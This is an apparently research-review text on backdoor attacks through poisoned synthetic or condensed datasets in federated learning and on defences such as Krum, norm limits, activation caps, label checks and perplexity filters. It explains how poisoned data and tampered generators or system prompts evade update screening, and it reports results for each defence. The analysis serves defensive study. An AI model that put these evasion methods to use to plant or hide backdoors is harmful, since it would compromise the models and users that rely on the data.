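Arazzi and colleagues developed Secure Federated Data Distillation (SFDD), a system in which clients condense their data together. The server starts with random images and sends them to all clients. Each client adjusts the pixels to match the gradients from its private data and returns its version. The server averages these versions with FedAvg and sends out the average to begin the next round. This produces a shared condensed dataset that participants can later use to train new models.

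In the researchers' tests, SFDD resisted Doorping attacks by malicious clients when enough clients took part. This is largely because averaging dilutes one client's pixel changes, just as it dilutes a poisoned model update. In the next round, the honest clients adjust the images to match clean data again, which tends to remove what remains of the change. Doorping also relies on fitting the trigger to the model that guides the condensation, but each SFDD client uses its own randomly initialised model.

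This protection is weaker in a small group, since one client in a group of five has a fifth of the influence. A client could also multiply its pixel changes before uploading them, as in model replacement, and a plain weighted average would not stop this. SFDD also assumes that the clients' data are IID. If only the malicious client had examples of some class, no honest client could supply a clean gradient to correct the synthetic images for that class.

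Having more contributors does not help if someone alters the finished dataset, because the averaging is already over and everyone receives the same copy. With more recipients, the alteration would reach more models. An intruder on the server, or anyone who can replace the file in transit, could use the Dark Distillation method without having been a client. SFDD's privacy defence is designed for a server that follows the procedure but tries to reconstruct private images, not for one that changes the dataset.

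In systems like FedD3, each client sends the server its own condensed set, and the server does not average pixels across the sets. A malicious client is then in the same position as the dishonest data owner in SNEAKDOOR, and its poisoned images reach the server intact. If ten clients each send 100 images, the attacker supplies 100 of the 1,000. The SNEAKDOOR experiments did not test how well the backdoor survives this mixing, because the victims trained only on the attacker's set.

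| Attack | Who must be malicious | Needs the real data? | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorping | Condensation service | Yes | Central training, and by malicious clients in SFDD |
| SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop | Data owner | Yes | Central training |
| Dark Distillation | Anyone who can alter the finished set | No | Central training |

Other federated learning research has combined backdoors with condensation. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) uses condensation to help create a trigger and reports an attack success rate of up to 96.7% against federated transfer learning, in which participants' datasets overlap only slightly. Yang, Lv and colleagues also cite a 2024 conference paper, *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation for Federated Learning*.

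### How the risk differs from that of generated data

A condensed dataset comes from parties who hold real examples, so a server that trusts its clients and condenses with its own software does not depend on an outside generator. When a foundation model produces the data, an outsider can poison the examples by tampering with the instructions or the generator, without access to private data. Dark Distillation partly removes this difference because its attacker needs only the finished condensed dataset.

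The condensed datasets are also much smaller. The CIFAR-10 sets here contained between 10 and 500 images, while the main experiments on generated data used 10,000 examples per task. One person can look at every condensed image, but may not be able to tell whether any of them has been altered. A generated picture of a dog labeled "airplane" is obviously wrong, but condensed images are abstract even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang, Yan and colleagues point out that users may miss the alterations unless they can compare the images with the originals. A filter that checks whether a picture matches its label would also have little recognizable content to check.

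It is also unclear how long these backdoors would last in a federated system, because the main experiments end after the victim trains on the condensed set, before any training on clients' private data.

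## Do defences on client updates or on the model itself stop it?

Most federated defences screen the updates that clients send, because they were designed to catch malicious clients. Screening does little against a poisoned synthetic dataset. Li and colleagues tested six screening methods, and none brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 69% in the cross-silo CIFAR-10 tests. Defences that change the finished model were more effective. Removing neurons helped somewhat. Capping neurons' outputs reduced the ASR to between 2% and 24%, though the backdoor stays in the model's weights.

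### How a server screens updates

Suppose five clients upload changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 to a single parameter, and the client that uploads 5.0 is malicious. The plain average is 1.8, although the honest clients agree on about 1.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average can withstand even one malicious client. In this example, the honest changes add up to 4.0, so the attacker could make the average 5.0 by uploading 21, or produce any other average by uploading a different number.

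A norm limit is the simplest remedy. An update's norm is its overall length across all parameters, and the server shrinks any update $d_k$ that is longer than a limit $S$:

$$d_k \;\rightarrow\; d_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert d_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 1.5, the 5.0 becomes 1.5 and the average falls to 1.1. The server can also add random noise to the averaged model to disrupt any remaining changes from the attacker. Differential privacy uses the same two steps, so researchers often list the combination under that name.

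Norm limits and added noise have some success against malicious clients. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that norm limits considerably weakened the known attacks on a set of handwritten characters. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 16% with a norm limit and weak noise, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. On a collection of tweets, the same combination only reduced it to about 35%. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), however, limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

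Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's update and discards all the others. If there are $n$ clients and at most $f$ of them are malicious, client $i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's update and $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. The lowest score wins. In the example, $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so only the two closest updates count. Each 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02. The 5.0 scores 3.9² + 4.0² = 31.21. The server therefore changes the parameter by 1.0.

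Krum scores each update by its distance to the closest other updates and ignores distant ones, because attackers can collude. If the score counted every update, one attacker could upload an extreme value that dragged the centre of all the updates far from the honest ones. A second attacker could then upload that centre and be selected. The proof that Krum resists this requires $n$, the number of clients, to be larger than $2f + 2$, where $f$ is the number of attackers. It also assumes that the honest updates are random draws from one distribution, which is false when clients hold very different data.

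Three other methods use different tests for outliers. ClipCluster, which Bi and Li take from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), shortens long updates, groups the clients by the direction of their updates and averages the largest group. SignGuard averages the updates whose length and mix of positive and negative entries resemble the majority's. RFOUT checks each parameter separately and filters out extreme values. All three would shrink or discard the 5.0.

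### Why screening finds nothing to remove

Now suppose the fifth client is honest and uploads 1.0 like the others. Every method gives a result of about 1.0, and none of them has anything to remove. If the synthetic dataset is poisoned, the clients really are all honest, and the backdoor is in a part of the calculation that screening doesn't cover. The shared model after one round is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + F(d_1, \dots, d_n) + s_t$$

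where $w_t$ is the model that the server sent out, $F$ is the method for screening and combining the clients' changes, and $s_t$ is the change that the server makes when it distils on the synthetic dataset.

A poisoned starting model puts the backdoor in $w_t$. Comparing the clients' whole models instead of their changes doesn't expose it, because all of them contain the same $w_t$ and it cancels out:

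$$\lVert (w_t + d_i) - (w_t + d_j) \rVert = \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert$$

Poisoned distillation data puts the backdoor in $s_t$, which the server computes after the screening. Krum's mathematical guarantee still holds in both cases, but it ensures only that the chosen update is close to what the honest clients' data would produce. It does not cover where training started or what the server does afterwards.

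When the shared dataset is poisoned, the distillation step can plant the backdoor, even though it can look like a safeguard. Qin and colleagues list FedDF, which uses distillation, among the defences they tested against malicious clients.

In FedMD, the server receives only predictions, so it has no parameter updates to screen. Li and colleagues argued in the PAKDD paper that their attack could evade federated defences because the clients behave normally, but they didn't test it against any.

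### What happened in the tests

The IJCNN paper describes the tests, and Bi and Li report the same figures for these six methods. The researchers adjusted each defence, aiming to lose no more than 10 percentage points of clean accuracy. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo setting, where all clients used the same architecture.

| Defence | ASR, IID | Accuracy points lost, IID | ASR, non-IID | Accuracy points lost, non-IID |
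|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.67% | – | 90.43% | – |
| Norm limit | 72.42% | 3.14 | 71.13% | 0.74 |
| Norm limit and noise | 80.24% | 15.28 | 69.27% | 18.45 |
| Krum | 93.36% | 1.72 | 83.70% | 44.44 |
| ClipCluster | 92.83% | 0.50 | 89.40% | 0.28 |
| SignGuard | 92.77% | 0.21 | 89.80% | 0.20 |
| RFOUT | 92.84% | 0.02 | 90.43% | 0.29 |

With IID data, the four methods that look for outliers left the ASR at about 93%, the same as without a defence, as the formula predicts.

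On non-IID data, Krum reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 50%, a drop far beyond the limit the researchers had set, and the backdoor still worked 84% of the time. A client in this test may have pictures of only a few classes, so when the server adopts that client's update and discards the other nine, it loses most of what the group learned in that round.

The norm limit lowered the ASR by about 20 points, which is harder to explain. It also shrinks honest updates, and clean local training is one of the few things that weaken the backdoor, so a limit might be expected to preserve it. Neither paper explains the improvement. The limit was also unreliable, lowering the ASR only from 96.31% to 95.53% in the cross-device setting with IID data.

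The best result for any of the six methods on images came from CIFAR-100 with non-IID data in the cross-silo setting. The norm limit reduced the ASR there from 81.61% to 45.51%, and the version with noise reduced it to 43.74%. Both lowered accuracy by about four points. With IID data, however, the version with noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 15.90 points, from only 37.90%.

Noise was more useful on text. On non-IID AG-News, it cut the ASR from 71.00% to 38.76% and lowered accuracy by 8.97 points, just within the researchers' limit for accuracy loss. With IID data, it cut the ASR from 76.07% to 40.25% but lowered accuracy by 11.50 points. The norm limit by itself lowered the ASR by less than five points in both cases, so the noise probably caused most of the reduction. Random changes to a model's parameters can damage a backdoor wherever it came from, but they also damage performance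 on the ordinary task, which is why the accuracy losses were so large.

### Removing neurons

Pruning removes neurons from the model after training. It assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate. The clients run the model on their own clean data and record how active each neuron is. The server then combines these records and deletes the least active neurons. Unlike the screening methods, pruning uses real, clean data to examine the model itself.

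In the IJCNN paper's CIFAR-10 tests with identical architectures, pruning left an ASR between 62.98% and 84.79%. Pruning worked much better in one test on the AG-News text dataset, with IID data and identical architectures, where the ASR fell from 76.07% to 37.81% and accuracy dropped by only 0.31 points. In the other three AG-News tests, the ASR stayed between 63% and 71%. The paper gives exactly the same ASR (84.79%) and accuracy loss (0.56 points) for the cross-silo and cross-device image tests on IID data, which looks like a copying error.

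Li and colleagues suggest that pruning beat most of the screening methods because it comes after the last round of distillation, when the poisoned dataset can no longer restore the backdoor. That seems right, but they may have underestimated what pruning can do. They always removed 20% of the neurons, which lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points in the CIFAR-10 tests with identical architectures. They allowed the other defences to lower it by up to 10 points, so they could probably have pruned more.

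Pruning more neurons might still not be enough, because some respond strongly to both clean and triggered images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) found such neurons in ordinary, centrally trained CIFAR-10 models, as reported in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*. Deleting neurons that are idle on clean images leaves these in place. Fine-pruning, a related method they tested, left an ASR of 86.49% for a BadNets patch but only 0.37% for a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. Pruning's poor results on the white square are therefore not unique to federated learning.

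### Capping the neurons instead

Bi and Li keep every neuron but limit its activation, the number it passes on to the next layer. Triggered inputs often produce unusually large activations. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *MM-BD* that a network overfits to the trigger because it sees much the same pattern with the same label in every poisoned example, whereas real pictures of birds differ in species, angle and light. The trigger also has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the true class, which takes a strong response.

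Suppose a neuron adds its activation to the model's score for "airplane". For an ordinary picture of a dog, the activation is at most 2 and the score for "dog" is 6, so the model predicts "dog". Adding the trigger to the picture raises the activation to 10, so the model predicts "airplane". If the server caps the activation at 3, the ordinary picture's scores don't change, but the triggered picture scores 3 for "airplane" and 6 for "dog", so the model correctly predicts "dog".

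For faint triggers, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) gives a more general argument. Let $f(x)$ be the target class's score minus the true class's score, which is negative for a clean image that the model classifies correctly. Adding a small trigger $\delta$ changes it to approximately $f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$. For the target class to win, the second term has to be larger than $-f(x)$, and therefore

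$$\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert \ge \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

A faint trigger works only if a small change in the input causes a large change in the model's output. Once a neuron's output reaches its cap, the trigger can't raise it further, which can leave the model's response too weak for the trigger to work.

In Bi and Li's method, the server applies the caps after it has combined the clients' models and distilled the result. If $v$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and $z_l$ is the list of caps, the layer passes on $\min(v, z_l)$, taking the smaller number for each neuron. In ResNet-18, the caps apply to the last layer of each of the network's four main stages. The server leaves the model's parameters alone and chooses the caps by minimising

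$$H(\mathcal{Z}, \lambda) = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{syn}}} \sum_{c} \big[\overline{G}_c(x; \mathcal{Z}) - G_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert z_l \rVert_2$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all the caps, $G_c(x)$ is the original model's logit for class $c$, and $\overline{G}_c(x; \mathcal{Z})$ is the logit with the caps in place. The first term penalises caps that change the model's outputs on the synthetic dataset, and the second penalises large caps. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A good solution makes each cap as low as possible without interfering with normal inputs.

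The server also adjusts $\lambda$, which starts at 1. After each round, the server measures how much the caps reduce accuracy on the synthetic dataset. If the drop is below a set tolerance, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.1 to tighten the caps. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 1.1 to loosen them. Each round needs only a few passes, and there are far fewer caps than parameters, so the method takes little compute.

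### How well the caps work

Bi and Li tested the method on images only. Accuracy losses in the table are for clients with identical architectures.

| Setting | Data | ASR, no defence | ASR with caps | Accuracy points lost | ASR with caps, mixed architectures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10, IID | 92.67% | 4.68% | 3.14 | 5.98% |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 90.43% | 19.15% | 0.16 | 20.17% |
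| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100, IID | 88.99% | 8.34% | 4.70 | 9.92% |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100, non-IID | 81.61% | 2.47% | 4.60 | 3.36% |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10, IID | 96.31% | 11.81% | 4.08 | 16.57% |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 92.90% | 19.67% | 1.75 | 23.13% |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100, IID | 90.96% | 13.98% | 2.66 | 14.17% |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100, non-IID | 89.24% | 8.91% | 2.45 | 9.69% |

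These are by far the best results for any defence in this group. On non-IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo setting, the ASR was already 11.25% without an attack, so the backdoor may account for only about eight of the remaining 19 points. When there is no attack, the caps lower accuracy only slightly, by 1.48 points with IID data and 0.24 with non-IID data, so a server could use them as a precaution.

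The caps worked less well against Bi and Li's two malicious clients, which used the white square, the overlaid image and the SIG pattern as triggers. With the caps in place, the ASR was between 22.43% and 41.27%. The white square's ASR with IID data was 29.25%, compared with 4.68% when the same trigger came from the synthetic dataset.

This difference is surprising because the synthetic dataset should be clean when the attackers are clients, which ought to make the caps fit better. The amount of training on the trigger may explain the difference. The server trains on a poisoned synthetic dataset for far longer than two clients train on their own triggered images, so the model probably overfits to the trigger more and responds to it with larger activations, which are easier to cut off. In a small demonstration in *MM-BD*, the target class stood out more clearly with 100 poisoned examples than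 with 10.

If that is the reason, the caps might work less well against an attacker who poisoned less of the dataset. Bi and Li tested only a poisoning rate of 20%. But in one test of the *MM-BD* method from which theirs descends, the caps reduced the ASR from 81.50% to 2.32% when only 0.16% of the training data was poisoned. The researchers had fitted those caps on clean images, though.

### Fitting the caps on poisoned data

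A server that relies on synthetic data usually has no clean, real images, so Bi and Li fit the caps on the synthetic dataset, even though it may be poisoned. Their objective doesn't use the dataset's labels, which avoids training directly on the attacker's wrong answers. But it requires the capped model to reproduce the original model's outputs, which are the attacker's answers on triggered images.

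The example with one neuron shows the effect. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, 18% of the images contain the trigger. If the cap is $z$, each of these loses $10 - z$ from its "airplane" score, while clean images lose nothing as long as $z$ is at least 2. Averaged over the dataset, the quantity to minimise is

$$0.18\,(10 - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is least at $z = 10 - \lambda/0.36$. With $\lambda = 1$ the cap is 7.2, still above the 6 points for "dog", so the trigger still works. Only when $\lambda$ is above 1.44 does the cap fall below 6. On a clean dataset there would be no first term to resist, and the server would lower the cap to 2 or less at any positive $\lambda$. Poisoned fitting data doesn't make the defence impossible, but it means the server has to press harder.

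The rule for adjusting $\lambda$ may prevent the caps from stopping the trigger, because it uses accuracy on the synthetic dataset, which includes the attacker's labels. A poisoned model that labels a triggered dog "airplane" is scored as correct, and if the caps make it answer "dog", that is scored as a mistake. Caps that stopped the trigger on all 1,800 triggered images could lower the measured accuracy by up to 18 points. Bi and Li give the tolerance as 10%, and beyond that the rule loosens the caps. Taken literally, this would leave the trigger working on roughly 800 of the 1,800 images, or 44%.

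Yet they measured an ASR of 4.68% on test images. The caps may stop the trigger from working on new images while the model still gives the attacker's answer for synthetic images it has memorised. The caps may also have been tight already by the time $\lambda$ began to fall, since $\lambda$ changes by only about 10% at a time. The paper doesn't give the ASR on the synthetic images, which would help show what happened.

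Fitting the caps on cleaner data would avoid the problem. *PAD-FT* (2024), a defence for ordinary training, selects a subset of the suspect data that appears clean and fits the caps on that. With 20 clean images per class, the caps in *MM-BD* reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.8%. Clients in a federated system already hold real images, so each could perhaps fit its own caps after training, though Bi and Li didn't try this.

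### The weights keep the backdoor

During training, the server sends clients the model without its caps and releases the caps only afterwards, so that a malicious client cannot adapt its updates to them. This precaution is sensible, but it has a drawback.

In the published procedure, clients never train the capped model and the server never uses it for the next round, so the caps don't affect the weights. Distillation keeps strengthening the backdoor until the last round, and the caps then have to contain it at full strength. A phone keyboard or hospital system that used each new version of the model during training would have no protection until training ended.

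The protection lasts only while the activation caps stay in place. Anyone who copies the parameters into standard software without the caps gets the poisoned model back. The same could happen if a client converted the model to another format or used the uncapped weights to start a new project. Further training could also change the activations, so the old caps might no longer fit. Fine-tuning that removed the backdoor from the weights would not have this weakness.

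### Triggers that stay below the caps

For the synthetic-data attack, Bi and Li tested only the white square trigger. Activation caps are well suited to blocking this trigger because it produces large activations in particular neurons. A trigger that raises many activations slightly would be harder to stop, because a cap low enough to block it would also reduce normal activations.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested one such trigger in both of their papers, a faint chessboard pattern across the whole image that changes each pixel by about 1% of its range. With 20 clean images per class, the caps in *MM-BD* did nothing against it, and the ASR stayed above 99%. With 500 images per class, the ASR was still above 50%.

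The 2023 paper improved on this by choosing caps that limit how far any class's score can get ahead of the others. With 50 clean images per class, the ASR for the chessboard averaged 26.19%, compared with 81.77% for the older caps. The standard deviation was 36 points, so the defence probably worked well in some runs and badly in others. An extension runs the model with and without the caps and flags an input if the winning class's lead shrinks abnormally. This lowered the chessboard's ASR to 0.45%. A federated client with both the weights and the caps could run the same comparison, using its own data to decide what counts as abnormal.

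The malicious-client tests are somewhat reassuring because the overlaid image and the SIG pattern, like the chessboard, cover the whole picture. The caps left more of the overlaid image's backdoor than of the white square's, but less of SIG's when the data was IID. But neither pattern is as faint as the chessboard, and an attacker who can only tamper with a text prompt couldn't get such a precise pattern into the synthetic images.

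Bi and Li did not test an attacker who knows about the caps and tries to get around them. Wang and colleagues report that their 2023 method is robust to such attackers in ordinary training. *MM-BD* also presents a strong adaptive attack, but it targets the paper's backdoor detection method, not the caps. In that attack, the attacker controls the training process and penalises the large score differences that would reveal the backdoor. Someone who supplies a finished starting model could do this, but someone who only poisons a dataset cannot change the server's training in this way and can only choose the trigger and examples.

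### Newer defences still look for malicious clients

More recent work has mostly tried to improve screening. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that most clients in each round are honest. The server finds the group of clients whose updates are most alike, treats it as trustworthy and excludes clients that differ too much from it. It also adjusts its sensitivity according to how widely the updates are spread, so that an attacker cannot plan around a fixed setting. This screening does not help if the clients treated as trustworthy all received the backdoor from the server.

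Screening is not very secure against skilled malicious clients either. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and of the honest clients' updates. One malicious client among 20 was then enough to defeat either a norm limit (90.49% ASR) or Krum (97.34% ASR). The attacker made its updates exactly as long as the norm limit allowed, or just close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select them.

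Fenaux and colleagues argue that a server needs two kinds of defence at once. Screening catches backdoors that make a client's update deviate a lot from the others. Fine-tuning the combined model on a little clean data removes backdoors that cause only a small deviation, because these are weak. In their experiments, the best combinations withstood every attack they tried, even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious.

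With a poisoned synthetic dataset, small deviations no longer imply a weak backdoor, because the server may have trained on the trigger for hundreds of passes even though no client's update deviates suspiciously. In the combined defence, screening would find nothing to remove, and fine-tuning would have to remove a much stronger backdoor than the theory assumes. When Fenaux and colleagues tested fine-tuning alone against a single client that had planted its backdoor deeply, the attack success rate was still 87.47%.

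Their fine-tuning also used up to 2,000 real examples, about 4% of the training data. A server that generates synthetic data because it has no real data would have to get these from a trusted client or from volunteers. With them, it could fine-tune after the final distillation, when the poisoned dataset can no longer reintroduce the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues did not test this, since all their attacks came from malicious clients.

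## Can poisoned synthetic data be caught before training?

A server can examine every example in its synthetic dataset, which it can't do with the clients' private data. Simple checks should expose the openly mislabelled datasets in the main federated experiments. A dataset whose triggered examples carry correct labels is much harder to catch.

None of the three papers that introduced the attack tests any such inspection. In the IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues tried update filters, noise and pruning, which all leave the dataset unchanged. In the workshop paper, Li and colleagues say the attack is hard to detect because little research exists on the robustness of foundation models, but they did not try to detect it. The published tests of screening come from outside federated learning.

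### Checking labels with another classifier

The most obvious check is to run an independent classifier over the dataset and set aside every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. FedDoG already does this with CLIP, but to improve data quality rather than security. Lu and colleagues dismiss open mislabelling as a way to attack pipelines that train on diffusion-generated images because they consider such mismatches too obvious.

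A rough calculation suggests that checking labels with an image classifier would catch most of the poisoned images. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, about 64% of the images labelled "airplane" show something else. Suppose the checker classifies 90% of synthetic images correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. It would then accept the false label on about 20 of the 1,800 triggered images and flag the other 1,780. It would also flag 820 of the 8,200 clean images, which a server can easily replace. The 20 triggered images left are fewer than a quarter of the 90 in the weakest attack that Li and colleagues tested. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, and a checker will mistake more birds than frogs for airplanes, so somewhat more triggered images would get through.

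Text is harder to check because the trigger can mislead the checker. In the workshop paper, models without a backdoor classified 11% to 42% of positive film reviews as negative when the token "cf" was present. A checker misled equally often would approve 110 to 420 of the 1,000 triggered reviews. The server could catch more of them by rechecking each review with unusual words removed, or by using a stronger language model as the checker.

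Clients could also check the synthetic data themselves, though nobody appears to have tested this. A hospital could train a small model from scratch on its own scans, run it over the synthetic dataset and report the examples where the model's prediction differs from the label. An outsider who tampered with the generator would have had no influence on that model. The hospital would have to do this before training on any synthetic data, and with non-IID data it could check only the classes that appear in its own scans.

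A label check misses poisoned images if the model doing the checking misclassifies them too. The clean-teacher attack uses only images that the teacher misclassifies as the target class, so a server that screened the data with that teacher would approve all of them. Ma and colleagues warn that simple label checks or filtering by the teacher may not remove these images, though they did not test a filter. A person would still notice a deer labelled "frog", and a different classifier might too. A server should therefore check labels with a model that the attacker could not have used to prepare the images, preferably one with a different architecture from the teacher's.

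### Searching for repeated words and patches

A server can also look for the trigger directly, since many backdoors depend on repeating the same pattern with the same label. For text, it can count how often each word or phrase occurs with each label. If a token has nothing to do with the label, and a share $p$ of all examples carry the target label, the chance that all $k$ examples containing the token carry it is about

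$$p^{k}$$

Suppose the attacker poisons only 1% of the positive reviews in a balanced set of 10,000. That makes 50 reviews containing "cf", all labelled negative, and $p$ is 0.505. The chance of all 50 being negative by accident is about one in 700 trillion. Ordinary words such as "dreadful" will also occur mostly with one label, so someone has to read the list of flagged words, but a meaningless token should be easy to spot. The sentence about a 3D film would be even easier to find, because a search for repeated sentences would return hundreds of identical copies.

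Images allow a similar search. If someone pasted the white square in with software, the same nine pixels are pure white in all 1,800 triggered images, and counting identical blocks at each position would reveal them. A tennis ball has no fixed position or size, so the server would need an object detector to count which objects appear under each label. Someone would then have to decide whether tennis balls belong among the cat images.

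These searches work only if the trigger is repeated almost exactly. They would miss a trigger such as a tone or a general subject, which a language model can express in different words each time.

### Looking for two groups within a class

A third approach needs no guess about the trigger's form. The server trains a model on the suspect data, extracts the features it computes for each example, and looks within each class for a group that stands apart. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) scores each example in a class by

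$$s_i = \big(v^{\top}(h_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the example's features, $\mu$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction in which the features vary most. The server removes the examples with the highest scores.

This works only if the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Suppose the clean and poisoned examples form two tight groups a distance $d$ apart, and the poisoned share is $q$. Their average is $qd$ from the clean group and $(1-q)d$ from the poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, $q$ is 0.31 for the airplane class, so the poisoned images are more than twice as far from the average and get the higher scores. At 20%, $q$ is 0.64, so the real airplanes get the higher scores, and the method would discard them and keep the cars, birds and cats.

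Clustering and label checks complement each other. When poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones, a quick look at the images or a count of the labels is enough to expose the poisoning. Clustering becomes more useful as the poisoned share falls.

### Triggers with correct labels

Lu and colleagues' tampered image generators add a faint pattern to correctly labelled pictures, so even a perfectly accurate label check would not detect the poisoning.

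Clustering also has trouble if the generator puts the pattern in every airplane, because the class then contains only one group. If half of the airplanes have the pattern, the two groups are equally far from the average, so the scores don't show which one to remove. A server with some real airplane pictures could add them for comparison and look for a consistent difference, though generated and real pictures also differ in harmless ways.

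Standard measures of image quality do little to help detect poisoned synthetic data. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values mean a closer match. On CIFAR-10, the clean generator scored 9.03, and the generators trained on fully poisoned target classes scored between 8.99 and 9.47. Two of the poisoned generators scored slightly better than the clean one.

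A second measure, the inception score, is higher when a standard classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many kinds among them. The score was 16.01 with the SIG trigger and 10.03 without a trigger, a large difference, although Lu and colleagues describe the poisoned generators' results on both measures as close to the clean generator's. A higher score is normally a good sign, so a server would notice the difference only by comparing the generator with a clean version of itself.

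Crude tampering was easier to see. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on poisoned images, the FID was 79.21, compared with 23.07 for a model fine-tuned on clean images. Their improved method lowered the FID to about 25.

### Filtering text for sudden surprises

The most detailed published test of a data filter comes from Liang and colleagues, whose attack hides a payload in otherwise normal answers. Their filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is low when text follows naturally and usually jumps at a sentence on an unrelated subject. The filter averages perplexity over a short sliding window and flags any text in which the average changes too abruptly.

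Liang and colleagues ran the detector on poisoned and clean training examples. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of the clean examples with a window of three tokens and 4.8% with a window of seven.

| How the attacker placed the payload | Share found, window of 3 | Share found, window of 7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At a random point | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| After a phrase chosen to help it spread | 45.6% | 19.6% |
| Same, in texts on a related subject | 49.2% | 16.4% |
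| After a chosen phrase, with linking sentences | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Same, in texts on a related subject | 33.2% | 10.0% |

The filter worked well only when the payload was placed carelessly. Adding linking sentences made the payload much harder to find. Liang and colleagues describe their defences as preliminary and ineffective against payloads with linking sentences.

The reported precision for that version, 68%, also overstates how well the filter would work on a real dataset. It implies that the test had equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, whereas the attack poisoned 2% of the generator's training data. In 10,000 examples with 200 poisoned, the filter would catch 58 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 1,330 clean ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly 24 flagged texts to find each poisoned one.

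A federated server would apply the filter to the generator's output, where the payload could be far more common. If half of the synthetic texts contained a well-hidden payload and the filter performed as it did in the test, removing every flagged text would lower the infected share only to 45%. Counting repeated phrases would probably work better there, since the payload has to recur.

### Training a probe model

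Before using a dataset, the server can train a small classifier on it to look for poisoned examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that models tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because a fixed trigger is simpler than the many forms a real class can take. The server could stop training early and inspect the examples on which the classifier already makes almost no error. A trigger such as a plain white square should be among the easiest things to learn, but a faint pattern that accompanies correct labels may stand out less.

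The server can also search the probe for a backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is suspect, and the method flags the model if the class's anomaly index, which measures how unusual the class is, exceeds 2.

Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers trained with images from their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and it detected neither of the two triggers they tried. The anomaly index was even lower for the smoothed version of the COMBAT trigger than for the original. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern, so it may have missed these triggers because they cover the whole image. Fine-pruning also failed, because no amount of pruning gave both a low ASR and good accuracy on clean images. They did not test any screening of the images themselves,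 and they trained one classifier centrally, without federated clients.

### Asking a second generator

Another option is to produce the dataset twice, with generators from different suppliers, and compare the results. A word, object or texture that accompanies a particular label in only one dataset is worth inspecting. The server could also train a probe on each dataset and test it on the other. If the first generator had put a faint pattern in every airplane, a probe trained on its images might rely on the pattern and so do unusually badly on the second generator's airplanes.

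Comparing the two datasets is useful only if they don't share the same weakness. A company that relays the server's queries could add the same malicious instruction to both requests, and both generators would then produce the same trigger. The second request therefore has to bypass that company. There are no published results for this check, and harmless differences in style between generators are enough to cause many false alarms.

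### Controlling the prompt, the model and the file

Preventing tampering may be easier than finding its effects among 10,000 examples. In the workshop paper's threat model, the malicious system prompt comes with the language model. An operator can defeat this version of the attack by reading the default prompt, replacing it with an approved one and restricting who may change it.

If another company handles the server's requests to the generator, it can add text after the server has logged them, so the server's log is not enough. The operator needs a record of the full prompt that reached the generator, or a direct connection to the generator's provider. An easier test is to send the same harmless request many times, both through the other company and directly to the provider, and compare how often each word and label appears in the answers.

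An operator who downloads a generator can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. A match rules out tampering during the download, but not poisoning by the publisher. It also doesn't cover the prompt template and other settings unless the operator checks those files too.

The finished dataset needs the same protection, especially if the server reuses it for distillation in every round. The server should verify the file each time it loads it. If it also stores the generator's version, the full prompt and the random seed for every example, it can regenerate a sample of the examples and compare them with the stored copies. An open image model with the same seed and settings should draw nearly the same picture, so a white square that someone pasted in afterwards would be missing from the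 new copy. This comparison would not reveal a pattern that comes from the model's weights, because the pattern would appear in both copies.

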